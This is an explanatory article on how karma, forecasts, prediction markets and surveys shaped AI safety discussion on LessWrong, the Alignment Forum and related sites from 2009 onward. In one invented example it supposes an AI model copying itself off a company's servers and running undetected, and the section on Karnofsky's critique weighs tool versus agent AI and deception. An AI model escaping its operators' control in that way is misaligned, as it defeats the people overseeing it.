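# How karma, forecasts, prediction markets and polls shaped discussion of AI safety

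## What karma, forecasts and polls measure

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. People work on it because they fear that a very capable system with the wrong goals could do irreversible harm. Much of the early argument about this took place on websites where readers score what they read or make numerical forecasts. The main ones are LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, the Effective Altruism Forum, Metaculus and Manifold.

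### Five websites

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about thinking clearly, and AI soon became one of its main subjects. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the running total is called karma. The site began as a copy of Reddit's code, according to *Improving on the Karma System*, a critique that a LessWrong user posted in 2021. Developers rebuilt the site from scratch in 2017 but kept karma as the main way of promoting content. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, now runs LessWrong largely on donations, and anyone can open an account.

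The same team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018, with much stricter membership requirements. It had 50 to 100 full members in 2021, when its operators updated the guide that includes *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*. Several existing members had to be excited about a candidate's work, and doing alignment research for a living was not enough. An independent board, made up mostly of people from alignment research organisations, oversees major decisions. Everything posted there also appears on LessWrong, where far more people can vote on it, but the two sites keep separate karma, according to the forum's *Welcome and FAQ*.

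Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Its members care about AI risk alongside causes such as global health and animal welfare. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the movement's forum, which opened in 2014 and relaunched in 2018, according to its wiki entry *Effective Altruism Forum*. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, the forum's departing head estimated that about one and a half full-time staff looked after it in 2026, down from about five before the cuts of 2025.

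Metaculus is a forecasting site founded by the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. In 2022 Metaculus became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Anyone can submit a forecast and nobody stakes money, though tournaments pay prizes. In August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the site's summer cup (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). In a separate contest that summer, ten professional forecasters finished only 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026), and a gap that small could easily be chance.

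Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money and is run by a company of the same name. Any user can open a market on any question, even "Will I enjoy moving to Miami", and decide how it resolves, according to the company's introduction on the EA Forum. Traders buy shares in Yes or No. If a Yes share costs 0.40 and pays 1 unit when the answer is yes, anyone who thinks the chance is above 40% expects to gain by buying. Their buying pushes the price up, which is why people read the price as a probability. New users start with 500 mana, the site's currency, which they cannot turn into cash, according to Manifold's *FAQ*. They could once donate it to charity at 100 mana to the dollar, according to the EA Forum's wiki entry on *Manifold Markets*.

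### Four quantities that look alike

All five sites produce numbers about ideas, and people often quote a number that measures one thing as if it measured another. An invented post shows how these measures differ.

Suppose a researcher argues on LessWrong that there is a 20% chance an AI model will copy itself out of a company's servers before 2029 and run elsewhere for a month before anyone notices. The researcher proposes a $1 million monitoring service. The post is clearly written and lays out every assumption, and it gets 150 karma within two days. The researcher then repeats the 20% figure in a comment. Readers can vote separately on whether a comment is right, and on that vote the comment ends at minus 40. Somebody turns the claim into a Metaculus question with a deadline and a standard of proof, and the combined forecast settles at 2%. Finally, a group of donors votes on how to divide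 a fund and puts the monitoring service near the top.

The four results in this example are consistent because they measure different things. Karma measures *approval of a contribution*: readers were glad to have the post and wanted more like it. The comment vote measures *agreement with a claim*, the forecast gives the *probability of an event*, and the donors' vote expresses *priority for money or effort*. Priority differs from probability because it also depends on how bad the event would be and how much the money would help. If an undetected escape would cost $50 billion, and the service would lower its chance from 2% to 1.8%, the expected saving is 0.002 × $50 billion, or $100 million, for $1 million spent. An event with a 60% chance that no donor can influence should get no money from the same fund.

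Karma is a net total, so a post with fifty points up and thirty down has the same score as one with twenty up and none down, even though voters disagreed only about the first. Karma also grows with the number of readers, which makes scores from different years hard to compare. Some voters look at the current score and vote to move it towards the total they think the post deserves, a habit that a LessWrong user asked about in *Do you vote based on what you think total karma should be?* If many people vote this way, the score is closer to a compromise between their views of what the post deserves than to a count of who liked it.

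Forecasting sites are stricter about what they ask. Metaculus distinguishes its questions from opinion polls because it wants predictions, not preferences, and because each question should have an answer everyone can check afterwards. A question about the United States' score in a named freedom index in 2050 meets that standard, but "When will the United States collapse?" does not. The site combines forecasts by taking the median, with more weight on recent ones. Leaving the weights aside, if five people put the probability of the escape at 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 40%, the median is 2% while the average is 9.8%, so a single alarmed forecaster barely moves the published figure. The drawback of this strictness is that the figure applies only to the written resolution criteria, the conditions that settle the question. In the invented case, an escape that lasted three weeks would count as No.

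Votes on priorities can affect how money is distributed. In the EA Forum's *Donation Election 2025* (2025), users ranked candidates for funding. When a candidate dropped out, its votes passed to more popular ones, until three remained. Voters could see the running totals and change their ballots in response, for instance by moving their top vote to a candidate on the edge of the final three, so a ballot could partly reflect a guess about how others would vote.

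### How a score changes an idea's standing

Karma most plainly affects what people see. LessWrong has ordered its list of new posts by a formula, borrowed from the technology site Hacker News, that divides a post's score by a power of its age. Posts that readers upvote therefore stay near the top longer, while posts with no votes sink quickly. The site also collapses comments with low scores. A post may sink because it is wrong or dull, or because it was published at a bad hour, and few people will come across it later to find out why. Moderators also choose about three posts a week to feature and send to a mailing list, which had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, and Alignment Forum members can use their own judgement to promote LessWrong posts to that forum.

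Readers also treat a karma score as evidence of what other people think. Someone unsure about an argument sees 150 beside it and gives it the benefit of the doubt, perhaps with another upvote. When enough people do this, the early votes decide the outcome and later votes add no new information, which economists call an information cascade. A commenter on an early LessWrong post, *Information cascades*, suspected this was happening because recent posts had scores of 0, 0, 2, 3, 3, 14, 19 and 23, with nothing between 3 and 14. Eight posts are very weak evidence, and differences in quality or in position on the page could produce the same gap. Voting towards a target score also counteracts cascades, since a reader who thinks a post deserves 40 will vote it down at 80. *Improving on the Karma System* concludes that bandwagons happen on balance, but is less confident of this because so many contrarians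 use the site.

A third effect is on the writer's reputation. Karma adds up across everything a person has posted, and forecasters build a public record of accuracy, so either can serve as a credential for that person's next idea. Alignment Forum membership is a similar credential, though people, not a formula, decide who gets it. *Play Money And Reputation Systems*, an Astral Codex Ten post on forecasting sites, called play money "a reputation system in disguise". It expressed a wish that big Wall Street firms would guarantee interviews to people on the leaderboards, but judged the scores "not good enough to survive having any real-world consequences".

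Finally, a high score gives a user more influence over other scores. On LessWrong, a strong vote (one given extra weight) is worth from 1 to 16 points depending on the voter's own karma, according to a table by jimrandomh and other editors of the site's wiki. Past approval therefore helps decide future approval. Forecasting sites can also give more influence to people with good records, but those records depend on accuracy. Metaculus has used forecasters' track records in a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, and a Manifold trader who has been right has more mana to move the next price. Someone who is agreeable but mistaken can gain karma for years, but would find it much harder to do well on a site that scores people against events, at least on questions that resolve.

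### When people aim at the number

Karma is an easily counted proxy for the quality of a piece of writing, which is hard to measure. The Alignment Forum's operators were open about using it this way. Their *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* lists "distributed rating of quality" among the advantages of a forum over journals and conferences, and glosses it as "peer review". A proxy works as long as the things that raise the number also tend to raise what it stands for. Once people try to raise the number directly, they look for the easiest way to do it, which may leave quality unchanged or make it worse. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

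*Improving on the Karma System* describes how karma might come to favor posts that please at a glance. Suppose one reader skims and votes on everything, while another thinks hard and votes rarely. If the skimmer gets through sixty posts in the time the other takes over two, the skimmer has thirty times the influence. Hard arguments get skipped, and writers adjust. The critic admitted to hearing an inner voice when writing in public that says, "You need to make it shorter and snappier." This is one writer's account of a temptation, without a count of how many LessWrong voters skim, and some long posts would be better shorter. There is firmer evidence from the EA Forum, but it concerns engagement, which the staff track, rather than karma. The departing head wrote in *Moving on from the EA Forum* that drama drives engagement most and also produces the worst comment sections, so staff who aimed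 only at engagement would have had a reason to encourage quarrels.

Forecasting sites have a better defence against dishonest forecasts, because they can design a score so that people expect to do best by reporting what they believe. The textbook example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. If someone believes an event has a 70% chance, reporting 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 90% to look bold raises it to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, and any report other than 70% also gives a higher expected penalty. Metaculus uses its own scoring rules, based on the same principle.

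Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* reports that events the site put at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and that its combined forecast beat 97.7% of entrants in a large 2024 contest. But that contest had a short horizon, as do most questions whose answers are known. The same page presents the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to do most mental work that people can do, as one of the site's most-cited questions. Forecasters may wait decades for a score on a question like that, and nobody would be alive to receive one for correctly predicting human extinction. Metaculus also concedes that taking the median doesn't help if the whole crowd is biased in the same direction.

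### Distorted compared with what?

People who complain that votes or forecasts have distorted AI safety need to say what an undistorted field would look like. The 2021 critic of karma proposed a standard for individual posts. Moderators would pick posts semi-randomly, rate each one carefully and explain the rating in public. Users whose own ratings had been close to the moderators' would gain weight in later votes. Anyone could then measure how far the popular vote was from the moderators' considered ratings. The weakness of this proposal is that it replaces the readers' taste with the moderators'. Another standard is whether people still found a post useful years later, or whether a forecast came true.

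The comparison is harder to make for research, because nobody has observed what researchers would have worked on if the scores had not been displayed. A change in what they worked on would not necessarily be a distortion. If a post's high karma draws ten people to a neglected problem, whether that makes the research worse depends on the merits of the problem and on what those people would have done otherwise.

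Influence on discussion is much easier to show than influence on research. Anyone can see a highly rated post stay on the front page and collect replies. If a topic gains karma in the spring and research jobs in the autumn, the votes may have led to the jobs, but a new grant or a surprising new model could have caused both. In *Metaculus Platform Development* (2024), for example, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $2.75 million for Metaculus because it believed better forecasts would help people working on AI and biosecurity make better decisions. The document doesn't identify a particular decision that forecasts influenced.

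The boldest claim of influence comes from Lightcone Infrastructure, an interested party. In its December 2025 appeal for donations, Lightcone stood by an earlier estimate that ideas from LessWrong had heavily influenced at least four-fifths of the leadership of the biggest AI companies, but it called the effect on readers' judgement "tricky to establish". It also quoted Matt Clifford, chair of the British research agency ARIA, who found while preparing for an AI summit that people in China categorised AI risks much as a LessWrong or EA Forum post would. Clifford added that he did not know how much of the similarity was causal. Even if all of it was, that would only be evidence that the writing spread. Showing that karma scores mattered would require cases where the same argument by the same author spread less because its score was lower.

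## 2009 to 2016: equal votes on the first LessWrong

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog where Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote about errors in human reasoning and the future of AI. Yudkowsky's essays from that time, known as the Sequences, gave the new site much of its vocabulary and many of its first readers. LessWrong ran on a copy of Reddit's software from 2009, and every vote moved a score by one point, whoever cast it. Anyone with an account could upvote, but users had to earn some karma before they could downvote.

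In an essay for the young site, Yudkowsky urged readers to downvote, arguing that good online communities die because they fail to defend themselves. A fool arrives and posts a great deal, he wrote, other members feel obliged to correct the mistakes, and the people with the best alternatives get bored and leave. He thought academics underrated this danger because universities already keep most people out with fees and grades. With karma, all readers could share the job of exclusion. Some hesitated to downvote because they feared they were only punishing disagreement. Yudkowsky told them to trust themselves, and bet that the comment was bad at least nine times in ten. He had no vote counts to support that figure, and readers annoyed by a conclusion are badly placed to judge the argument for it.

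### Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky published a long critique of Yudkowsky's own organisation, the Singularity Institute (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013). Karnofsky was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. He published it only on LessWrong because he believed that everyone who would be interested would see it there. It became the site's most upvoted article.

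Karnofsky began by restating the institute's argument that an AI vastly more intelligent than people might arrive within 20 to 100 years. It would probably have a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and enough power to reshape the world to get a high score. Because human values are a tiny part of what an AI could value, almost any utility function would lead to disaster unless the AI's designers took great care to make it "Friendly". The institute therefore wanted to develop a theory of Friendliness before anyone built such an AI.

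Karnofsky thought that even a successful Friendliness project would be extremely dangerous. He imagined that the institute had a formal argument for its AI's safety, checked by 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people, and still put the chance of a catastrophe above 90%. The proof could contain a mistake, or its formal definition of safety could differ from what the programmers meant. The programmers' own values could be disastrous when a powerful AI acted on them. The AI could also have the right goals but false beliefs about the world. Karnofsky quoted a LessWrong comment in which Wei Dai pointed out that cryptographers still make errors in security proofs after decades of practice. A small error would be enough for catastrophe by the institute's own reasoning, and its plan gave the programmers no chance to find the error by experiment.

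Karnofsky proposed "tool AI" as a safer approach. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user free to reject it. In his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given the data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool only displays it, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Since a tool isn't instructed to bring about P in the world, Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone. He thought a sufficiently capable tool might even help people solve the Friendliness problem.

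Karnofsky had heard several objections to this idea and tried to answer them:

- A tool might do something dangerous to get more data. He answered that it could treat its existing data as fixed and explain to its users what else it would like to collect.
- An AI that rewrites its own code might turn into an agent. He thought programmers could stop the process after a set number of rounds and get a better tool.
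- People racing for power might build agents anyway. He replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore Friendliness theory, so the remedy was security.

His remaining objection was that the theory depended on a sudden jump to general AI. If specialised systems improved gradually, they might change the world so much that a theory written in 2012 would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use, and gave a probability of over 90% that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would eventually seem irrelevant or unimportant.

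He was also unimpressed with the institute as an organisation. It had published an enormous amount without clearly answering these objections, and it had few impressive endorsements. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to support this. A thief had taken $118,803 from the institute in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget. Some supporters had told him that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation, given the stakes. Karnofsky rejected that argument and noted that Yudkowsky did too. He concluded that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than donating, though he considered reducing the risk of human extinction a fairly promising cause.

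### What the institute conceded

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft before publication, and Karnofsky printed his comment at the top of the post. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but never answered in clear writing. He put the complaint about tool AI in the second group.

In the comments Muehlhauser wrote that the institute now had a donor database and a strategic plan, and that three or four people regularly checked its bank accounts. He said many of the improvements came straight out of a beginner's guide to nonprofits. When he became director and telephoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation, and that donations had kept it going until it found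 Muehlhauser. The institute's changes were under way before May 2012, some of them since 2009, so Karnofsky's post cannot have started them, though it may have added urgency.

Another commenter recalled that the institute, an AI safety organisation, had used karma to assess participants in its visiting fellows programme. By this one person's recollection, the internal points were all for earning karma on LessWrong or writing conference papers, and fellows got none for finding and fixing problems in the organisation.

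The post had a clearer effect on the argument about tool AI. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had both published full replies by September 2012, and Yudkowsky sketched his position in the original thread. When a commenter suggested that the institute must believe any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent, Yudkowsky said he did not believe that. He argued that a powerful AI needs the right mathematics inside it whatever its designers call it, and that setting out to build a tool makes the mathematics only slightly easier to get right, though he did not rule out some difference in safety.

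Other commenters raised more practical problems. One was that if an AI's plan was too complicated to understand, people who followed it step by step might hand over control of the world without noticing. A system administrator said that in ordinary automation, you write a program that answers a question, and once it answers reliably, you let it act without asking you. This is a better objection than the race for power, because it applies even if programmers aren't reckless and just want to save time. Karnofsky had himself proposed giving a tool more autonomy over data collection once the human checks had gone well. None of this answers his complaint that the institute should have published such arguments years earlier.

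### Would an unknown critic have done as well?

Defenders of LessWrong could point out that its members had given their highest score to Karnofsky's attack on the founder's own organisation, so voters did not bury all criticism of Yudkowsky. Their reasons for upvoting it are less clear. Several commenters praised Karnofsky's courtesy and the work he had put in. One suspected that most readers liked the post because it summarised what they already thought, since its main points came up on the site all the time. If so, the score partly measured agreement, and is weaker evidence of how voters treated views they disliked.

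A persistent critic in the comments argued that Karnofsky's reputation had made the difference. The critic said that less prominent people had made similar points in the site's Discussion section and readers had almost ignored them, and that politics and the karma system were still taboo. Muehlhauser had already linked to several critical posts and comments with high scores. The critic's example was a dissenting comment that editors had not promoted, which the critic said had almost 800 responses. The comment had 32 replies, the whole page had almost 800, and editors could promote only posts.

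The critic's comments lost karma, and an opponent attributed this to factual errors like that one. The critic answered that voters would have forgiven the same errors in somebody they agreed with. A third commenter, who often got upvotes for criticising popular views on the site, thought most people who complained of bias had argued badly or been rude. But this commenter also gave an example of a double standard, in which two comments in one exchange were about equally rude and equally well argued, yet one stood at +10 and the other at −7. One pair is weak evidence, but comparing comments of similar tone and quality is the right way to check for bias.

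One defender of the votes said that a downvoted post deserves its downvotes by definition, because the only standard is whether the post suits the forum. The critic objected that under this definition the voters could never be biased. That seems right, because if the score defines what a post deserves, nobody can show that the score is wrong. Publishing Karnofsky's arguments under an unknown name would have been a fairer test, but nobody tried it. His success is a poor guide to how ordinary members fared, since few of them ran a charity evaluator or could get the institute's director to review a draft.

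### What members believed about AI

The early surveys give some idea of what these voters thought. Scott Alexander, who now writes Astral Codex Ten, ran the first one in 2009 and got 166 responses, 160 of them from men. In *Survey Results*, the average respondent gave humanity a 73% chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe that killed more than 90% of people. The median guess for the Singularity, the point at which smarter-than-human AI transforms the world, was 2067. Of the 114 people with an opinion, 85 sided with Yudkowsky, who expected a single AI to improve itself very quickly, over Hanson, who expected progress to be spread across the economy.

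The next survey drew 1,090 people, of whom only 43 were involved in AI. According to *2011 Survey Results* (2011), the average estimate of the chance of avoiding catastrophe was now 68%, and the median date for the Singularity had moved to 2080. The catastrophe respondents feared most was an engineered pandemic (17.8%), followed by unfriendly AI (16.5%) and nuclear war (13.9%). A commenter said this looked bad for the Singularity Institute, since 38.5% of respondents had read at least three quarters of the Sequences. In 2012, with 1,195 respondents, AI fell to 13.5%, behind engineered pandemics at 23% and environmental collapse at 14.5%.

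These figures show that Yudkowsky's main concern was a minority choice among people who answered surveys on his own site. They don't measure how likely members thought an AI catastrophe was. Someone who thought a pandemic slightly likelier than an AI disaster would count only towards the pandemic total, even if they considered both quite likely.

Concern about AI was more common among the most involved members. A commenter on *2011 Survey Results* combined each person's karma, time in the community and reading of the Sequences into one measure of membership, and compared it with the answers of 822 respondents. People who scored higher were more likely to name AI as the greatest risk and expected the Singularity sooner. The Sequences may have persuaded them, people who already worried about AI may have stayed longer and posted more, or voters may have given more karma to people who shared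 the worry. A single survey cannot separate these explanations, and the combined measure does not isolate karma.

### Mass downvoting

Equal votes still let one user downvote another's comments in bulk, regardless of the quality of their arguments about AI. In 2014 a user called Jiro asked the software's maintainers to find out who was downvoting old comments. They found that another user, Eugine Nier, had cast hundreds of downvotes against Jiro, covering more than half of everything Jiro had written.

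The case went to Kaj Sotala, one of ten users made moderators because they had the most karma at the time. Sotala had been told to use moderator powers against spam, and asked readers for guidance in *[meta] Policy for dealing with users suspected/guilty of mass-downvote harassment* (2014). Further checks showed that Nier was also by far the biggest downvoter of at least six other members. Sotala reported in *[moderator action] Eugine_Nier is now banned for mass downvote harassment* (2014) that one of them had received 26 times as many downvotes from Nier as from the next-biggest downvoter.

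Nier admitted it and said that karma was failing to keep out weak material, so users who were not rational enough needed "weeding". This is close to Yudkowsky's case for the downvote, except that Yudkowsky had asked readers to judge comments rather than people. One supporter of the ban also appealed to Yudkowsky's essay. Several members objected that Nier sometimes wrote insightful comments and should have lost only the ability to vote.

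The software could not stop this because each vote, taken alone, was legitimate. A limit of one vote per comment does little to restrain someone who votes on every comment a person has ever made. If most old comments have only a vote or two, a single hostile reader can turn hundreds of them negative. In 2013, the user MugaSofer came back after a few days away to find that their karma had fallen from more than 1,200 to −80. The main culprit in that case was somebody else, who had cast a net 1,625 downvotes against MugaSofer and later apologised.

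Other cases were less clear. The ten users who downvoted brazil84 the most had net totals of 150, 74, 55, 36 and so on down to 17. The votes could have come from one or two people with a grudge, or from a lot of people who disliked the comments, and Sotala was reluctant to reverse votes on that evidence.

The ban failed at first because a banned user could still vote. The developers fixed that within three weeks, but Nier kept returning under new names. The new accounts needed karma before they could downvote, and other members believed that Nier got it by posting popular quotations and upvoting himself from fake accounts. One member estimated that more than 20 people tried to vote down one of his later posts, which still ended up at about +20.

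Members suggested fixes. A contributor to *Do you want to be like Kuro5hin* wanted to restrict downvoting to people who had written a well-received post, and to cap weekly downvotes. Viliam, who had also served as a moderator, replied that the rule should target the fake accounts, since downvotes themselves were not the problem. Someone else proposed requiring about 250 karma to vote at all. In the 2012 survey, three quarters of the people who reported their karma had 136 or less, so this rule would have barred most of them from voting, though many rarely took part anyway. Votes stayed equal until the 2017 redesign.

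### Why people left

Some members left or withdrew because of the downvoting. A contributor to *Downvote stalkers* had heard several people at meetups say that they used to post often but had been mass-downvoted and now commented only on Alexander's blog. One of Nier's targets wrote under the ban announcement that the falling karma had made visiting the site unpleasant. Another, daenerys, had moved to Facebook and did not expect to return, but also liked the friendlier conversation there. The quarrels were largely about politics, so any harm to the discussion of AI came mainly from losing people who might have joined it.

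Participation on LessWrong had declined by 2016. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) reports that 668 respondents had commented on the site at some time, but only 312 had done so in the past year. The survey also found that 84.6% of respondents had not commented in the past year, but this figure overstates the decline because the survey also went out to readers of other sites, and more than half the respondents had never had a LessWrong account. More than twice as many respondents were active on Alexander's blog, then called Slate Star Codex, as on LessWrong.

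Vote abuse probably contributed less to LessWrong's decline than the loss of its best writers. Yudkowsky had stopped contributing much and now wrote on Facebook, and Alexander had moved to his own blog, partly to write about politics. The timing also suggests other causes. Survey responses grew more than sixfold between 2009 and 2011, but by less than a tenth in 2012, two years before the ban. In the 2016 survey, the most common complaints about LessWrong at its peak were narrow scholarship, arrogance, an unwelcoming atmosphere and too much theory. Those who said what would bring them back mostly wanted better things to read.

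Of the 1,459 people who said how much a successor site should focus on AI, 31% wanted less than LessWrong had offered and 13% wanted more.

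## 2017 to 2021: votes weighted by reputation

In September 2017 Oliver Habryka, the main developer of a rebuilt LessWrong, published a plan for reviving the site. He had worked on it for four months, with $80,000 from the Centre for Effective Altruism and $10,000 from a private donor. He thought LessWrong had decayed because nobody had the authority, time and money to look after it. For instance, letting users post a simple link would have taken three weeks of collecting permissions and hiring a contractor who understood the old Reddit code. With the new code he could do it in an afternoon.

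### Why some votes should count for more

Habryka wanted LessWrong to accumulate knowledge the way physics does. Physicists publish new ideas in journals, and the best end up in the textbooks that the next generation learns from. LessWrong's members had one textbook, the Sequences, which was about a decade old. They now argued much of the time on Facebook, where a good discussion was hard to find a week later. The new site therefore gave the Sequences and Scott Alexander's collected essays a permanent place on the front page. Any user could also arrange posts into an ordered series for others to read and vote on.

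He also wanted to spare readers the weaker posts without stopping beginners from writing them. The old site listed discussion posts by date, regardless of what readers thought of them. Under the plan, only the author's subscribers and visitors to the author's page would see a new post until a moderator or high-karma user promoted it. The front page would then rank it by karma and age.

Both aims depended on who judged the posts. Habryka thought it important that "people having the most significant insights are able to shape a field more". He reasoned that someone who regularly has good ideas is also better at noticing other people's. The two skills probably go together, but only loosely. One commenter expected that some people who wrote good comments would make bad moderators, and wanted the researcher Carl Shulman's votes to count for more even if he never commented.

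The first formula made each vote worth the base-5 logarithm of the voter's total karma:

vote weight = log₅(karma)

Each extra point of voting weight required five times as much karma, so voting weight grew far more slowly than karma. A user with 625 karma (5⁴) had a vote worth 4 points, and a user with 15,625 karma (5⁶) had a vote worth 6.

Habryka was also experimenting with an alternative based on PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages. PageRank gives a link from an important page more weight than a link from an obscure one. In the karma version, a user's standing would depend on the standing of the people who upvoted them. Everyone's score would therefore depend on other people's scores, but linear algebra can solve for them all together. Suppose Ann upvotes only Bob, Bob upvotes Ann and Cat equally, and Cat upvotes only Ann. If everyone passes on all their trust, the only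 stable division of 100 points is 40 for Ann, 40 for Bob and 20 for Cat. Bob gets more than Cat, although each has only one upvoter, because Ann passes all her trust to Bob and Bob passes only half of his to Cat.

A commenter warned that people could create a ring of fake accounts that upvoted one another, and proposed starting the calculation from a few accounts the site's operators named as trustworthy. This would have prevented the abuse, but everyone's standing would then have depended on which accounts the operators chose. LessWrong kept weights based on total karma.

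Weighting made fake accounts less useful, since a new one could cast only a weak vote. But in 2018 the moderators were still deleting about ten comments a week by Eugine Nier, the mass downvoter banned in 2014, and a bug in the code that reversed his votes once left about 80 of his votes in place. Habryka also planned a vote, open only to people who already had 1,000 karma, on whether to adopt the new site.

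### Normal and strong votes

In mid-2018 the developers gave every user two sizes of vote, normal and strong. Raymond Arnold, a member of the team, explained that people upvote either to encourage a helpful remark in a conversation or because they think everyone should read something. When both produce the same vote, a reader who comes back later for the most important comments has to dig through a lot of pleasant ones. A normal vote took one click, while a strong vote required the user to hold the button down, which the team hoped would be just inconvenient enough to keep people from using it on everything.

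The developers considered another logarithmic scale but didn't like the numbers it gave, so they picked values that felt right. LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, last edited in April 2024, has the current ones, and the EA Forum's *Vote strength* has the same table:

| Voter's karma (at least) | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
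| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

In the original version, a normal vote from a user with 25,000 karma was worth 3. LessWrong cut this to 2 in February 2020. A user with 10,000 karma has only twice the normal vote of a user with 10 karma, and four and a half times the strong vote.

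When the new votes were introduced, the software automatically cast a strong vote for every comment on its author's behalf. A reader complained that because most comments attract few votes, the typical score reflected who had written the comment more than what anyone else thought of it. *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018) announced that the developers had switched the automatic vote to a normal one. The same update raised the harder problem that people downvote much less often than they upvote, so somebody who posts a lot of unremarkable comments will still tend to gain karma, and with it a stronger vote.

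### Two votes against twenty

Suppose a newcomer publishes a criticism of a popular alignment idea. Twenty people with less than 1,000 karma each give it a normal upvote, worth 1 point. Two people with 10,000 karma think it is badly wrong and give it strong downvotes, worth 9 points each. Leaving out the author's own vote, the score is 20 − 18 = 2. If every vote counted equally, the score would be 20 − 2 = 18.

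The score then affects how long people see the post, because LessWrong divides it by a power of the post's age. Take 1.5 as an illustrative power, and compare the criticism with a post that has 20 points and is 24 hours old. The criticism falls to the same rank when

2 / t^1.5 = 20 / 24^1.5, so t = 24 × (2/20)^(2/3) ≈ 5 hours.

With equal votes it would have taken about 22 hours. Two people have therefore shortened the post's time near the top of the page by some 17 hours, during which other readers might have voted it back up. If the downvotes come late in the day, the post avoids most of this loss. The outcome also depends heavily on who uses strong votes, which are cast by holding the button down. If the twenty supporters had each had 100 karma and cast a strong vote, their votes would have been worth 60 points and the post would have finished on 42.

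LessWrong took its ranking formula from Hacker News, which does not give its leading users this power. Hacker News says in its FAQ that posts by users with more karma do not rank higher, and that moderators and anti-abuse software also affect the order. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) found penalties on 20% of front-page stories.

### An invitation-only forum for alignment researchers

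The Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, relied even more heavily on reputation. It replaced a site devoted to agent foundations, a mathematical approach to AI safety that MIRI had championed. The team wanted researchers with other approaches to join the discussion. The founding members came from organisations such as MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley.

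Before the AI Alignment Forum launched, its team asked the people it had invited what they wanted to read, and 34 replied. They rated each kind of post out of 5, where a 2 meant one such post every three or four months and a 4 meant one every week or two. According to the forum's launch FAQ, theory of the sort MIRI and CHAI produced averaged 4.4, machine-learning research like that of the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind averaged 4.2, and forecasts of advanced AI averaged 2.2.

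Only members could post directly to the forum, but others could earn Alignment Forum karma, and vote with it, once a member had promoted their work from LessWrong. LessWrong displayed this karma beside its own, so readers could compare the specialists' rating with the general one. One early commenter hated the visible "status stratification" and asked the team to hide it.

It was unclear how to join the Alignment Forum. When someone asked in *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, an administrator replied that they had just approved three or four old applications. People usually got in by writing LessWrong comments good enough for promotion, doing alignment work that the administrator recognised and liked, or attending an event whose participants the team thought should all be members. The last two routes favoured people who already had connections in the field.

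In 2021 a researcher whom the moderators had refused membership published *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, which described a "long and opaque process". The researcher had co-written summaries of 70 papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get the summaries onto the forum. The researcher was also concerned that other scientists might take the forum for an old boys' club, or wonder why they had to post on a website about rationality to reach people working on AI safety.

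One of the forum's operators replied that the team never answered applications and only looked at them when it next sent out invitations. The operator said that membership was more like a seat on a conference committee than permission to submit a paper, and that anyone could be heard by posting on LessWrong. The operator opposed trial memberships because people who lost access would be angrier than people who had never had it, and said that explaining every rejection would take two or three full-time staff.

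These are reasonable excuses for a small team. More damagingly, the operator also conceded that the moderators might have a blind spot about interpretability, since they had not followed its literature closely, and that they might later feel "really silly" for having turned this researcher down. Gatekeepers who know some areas better than others will tend to admit people who know the same areas. The operator proposed letting outsiders submit work for review within three business days, with a one-sentence reason for any refusal. The forum's *Welcome and FAQ*, which the team revised in August 2021, lists posting without review among members' privileges.

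### The EA Forum adopts the system

The Effective Altruism Forum adopted weighted votes in 2018, partly because its hosting company planned to stop supporting the forum's old software at the end of the year. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) considered patching that software, buying a standard package or building a site from scratch, but decided to copy LessWrong's code. CEA staff also liked LessWrong's voting rules. They thought established contributors should have more say than new users, though they listed greater "elitism" among the risks and said they did not want a tyranny of a few users. They were reassured that the users with the most karma held very different views from one another. At the time, nobody on the forum had a strong vote worth more than 8.

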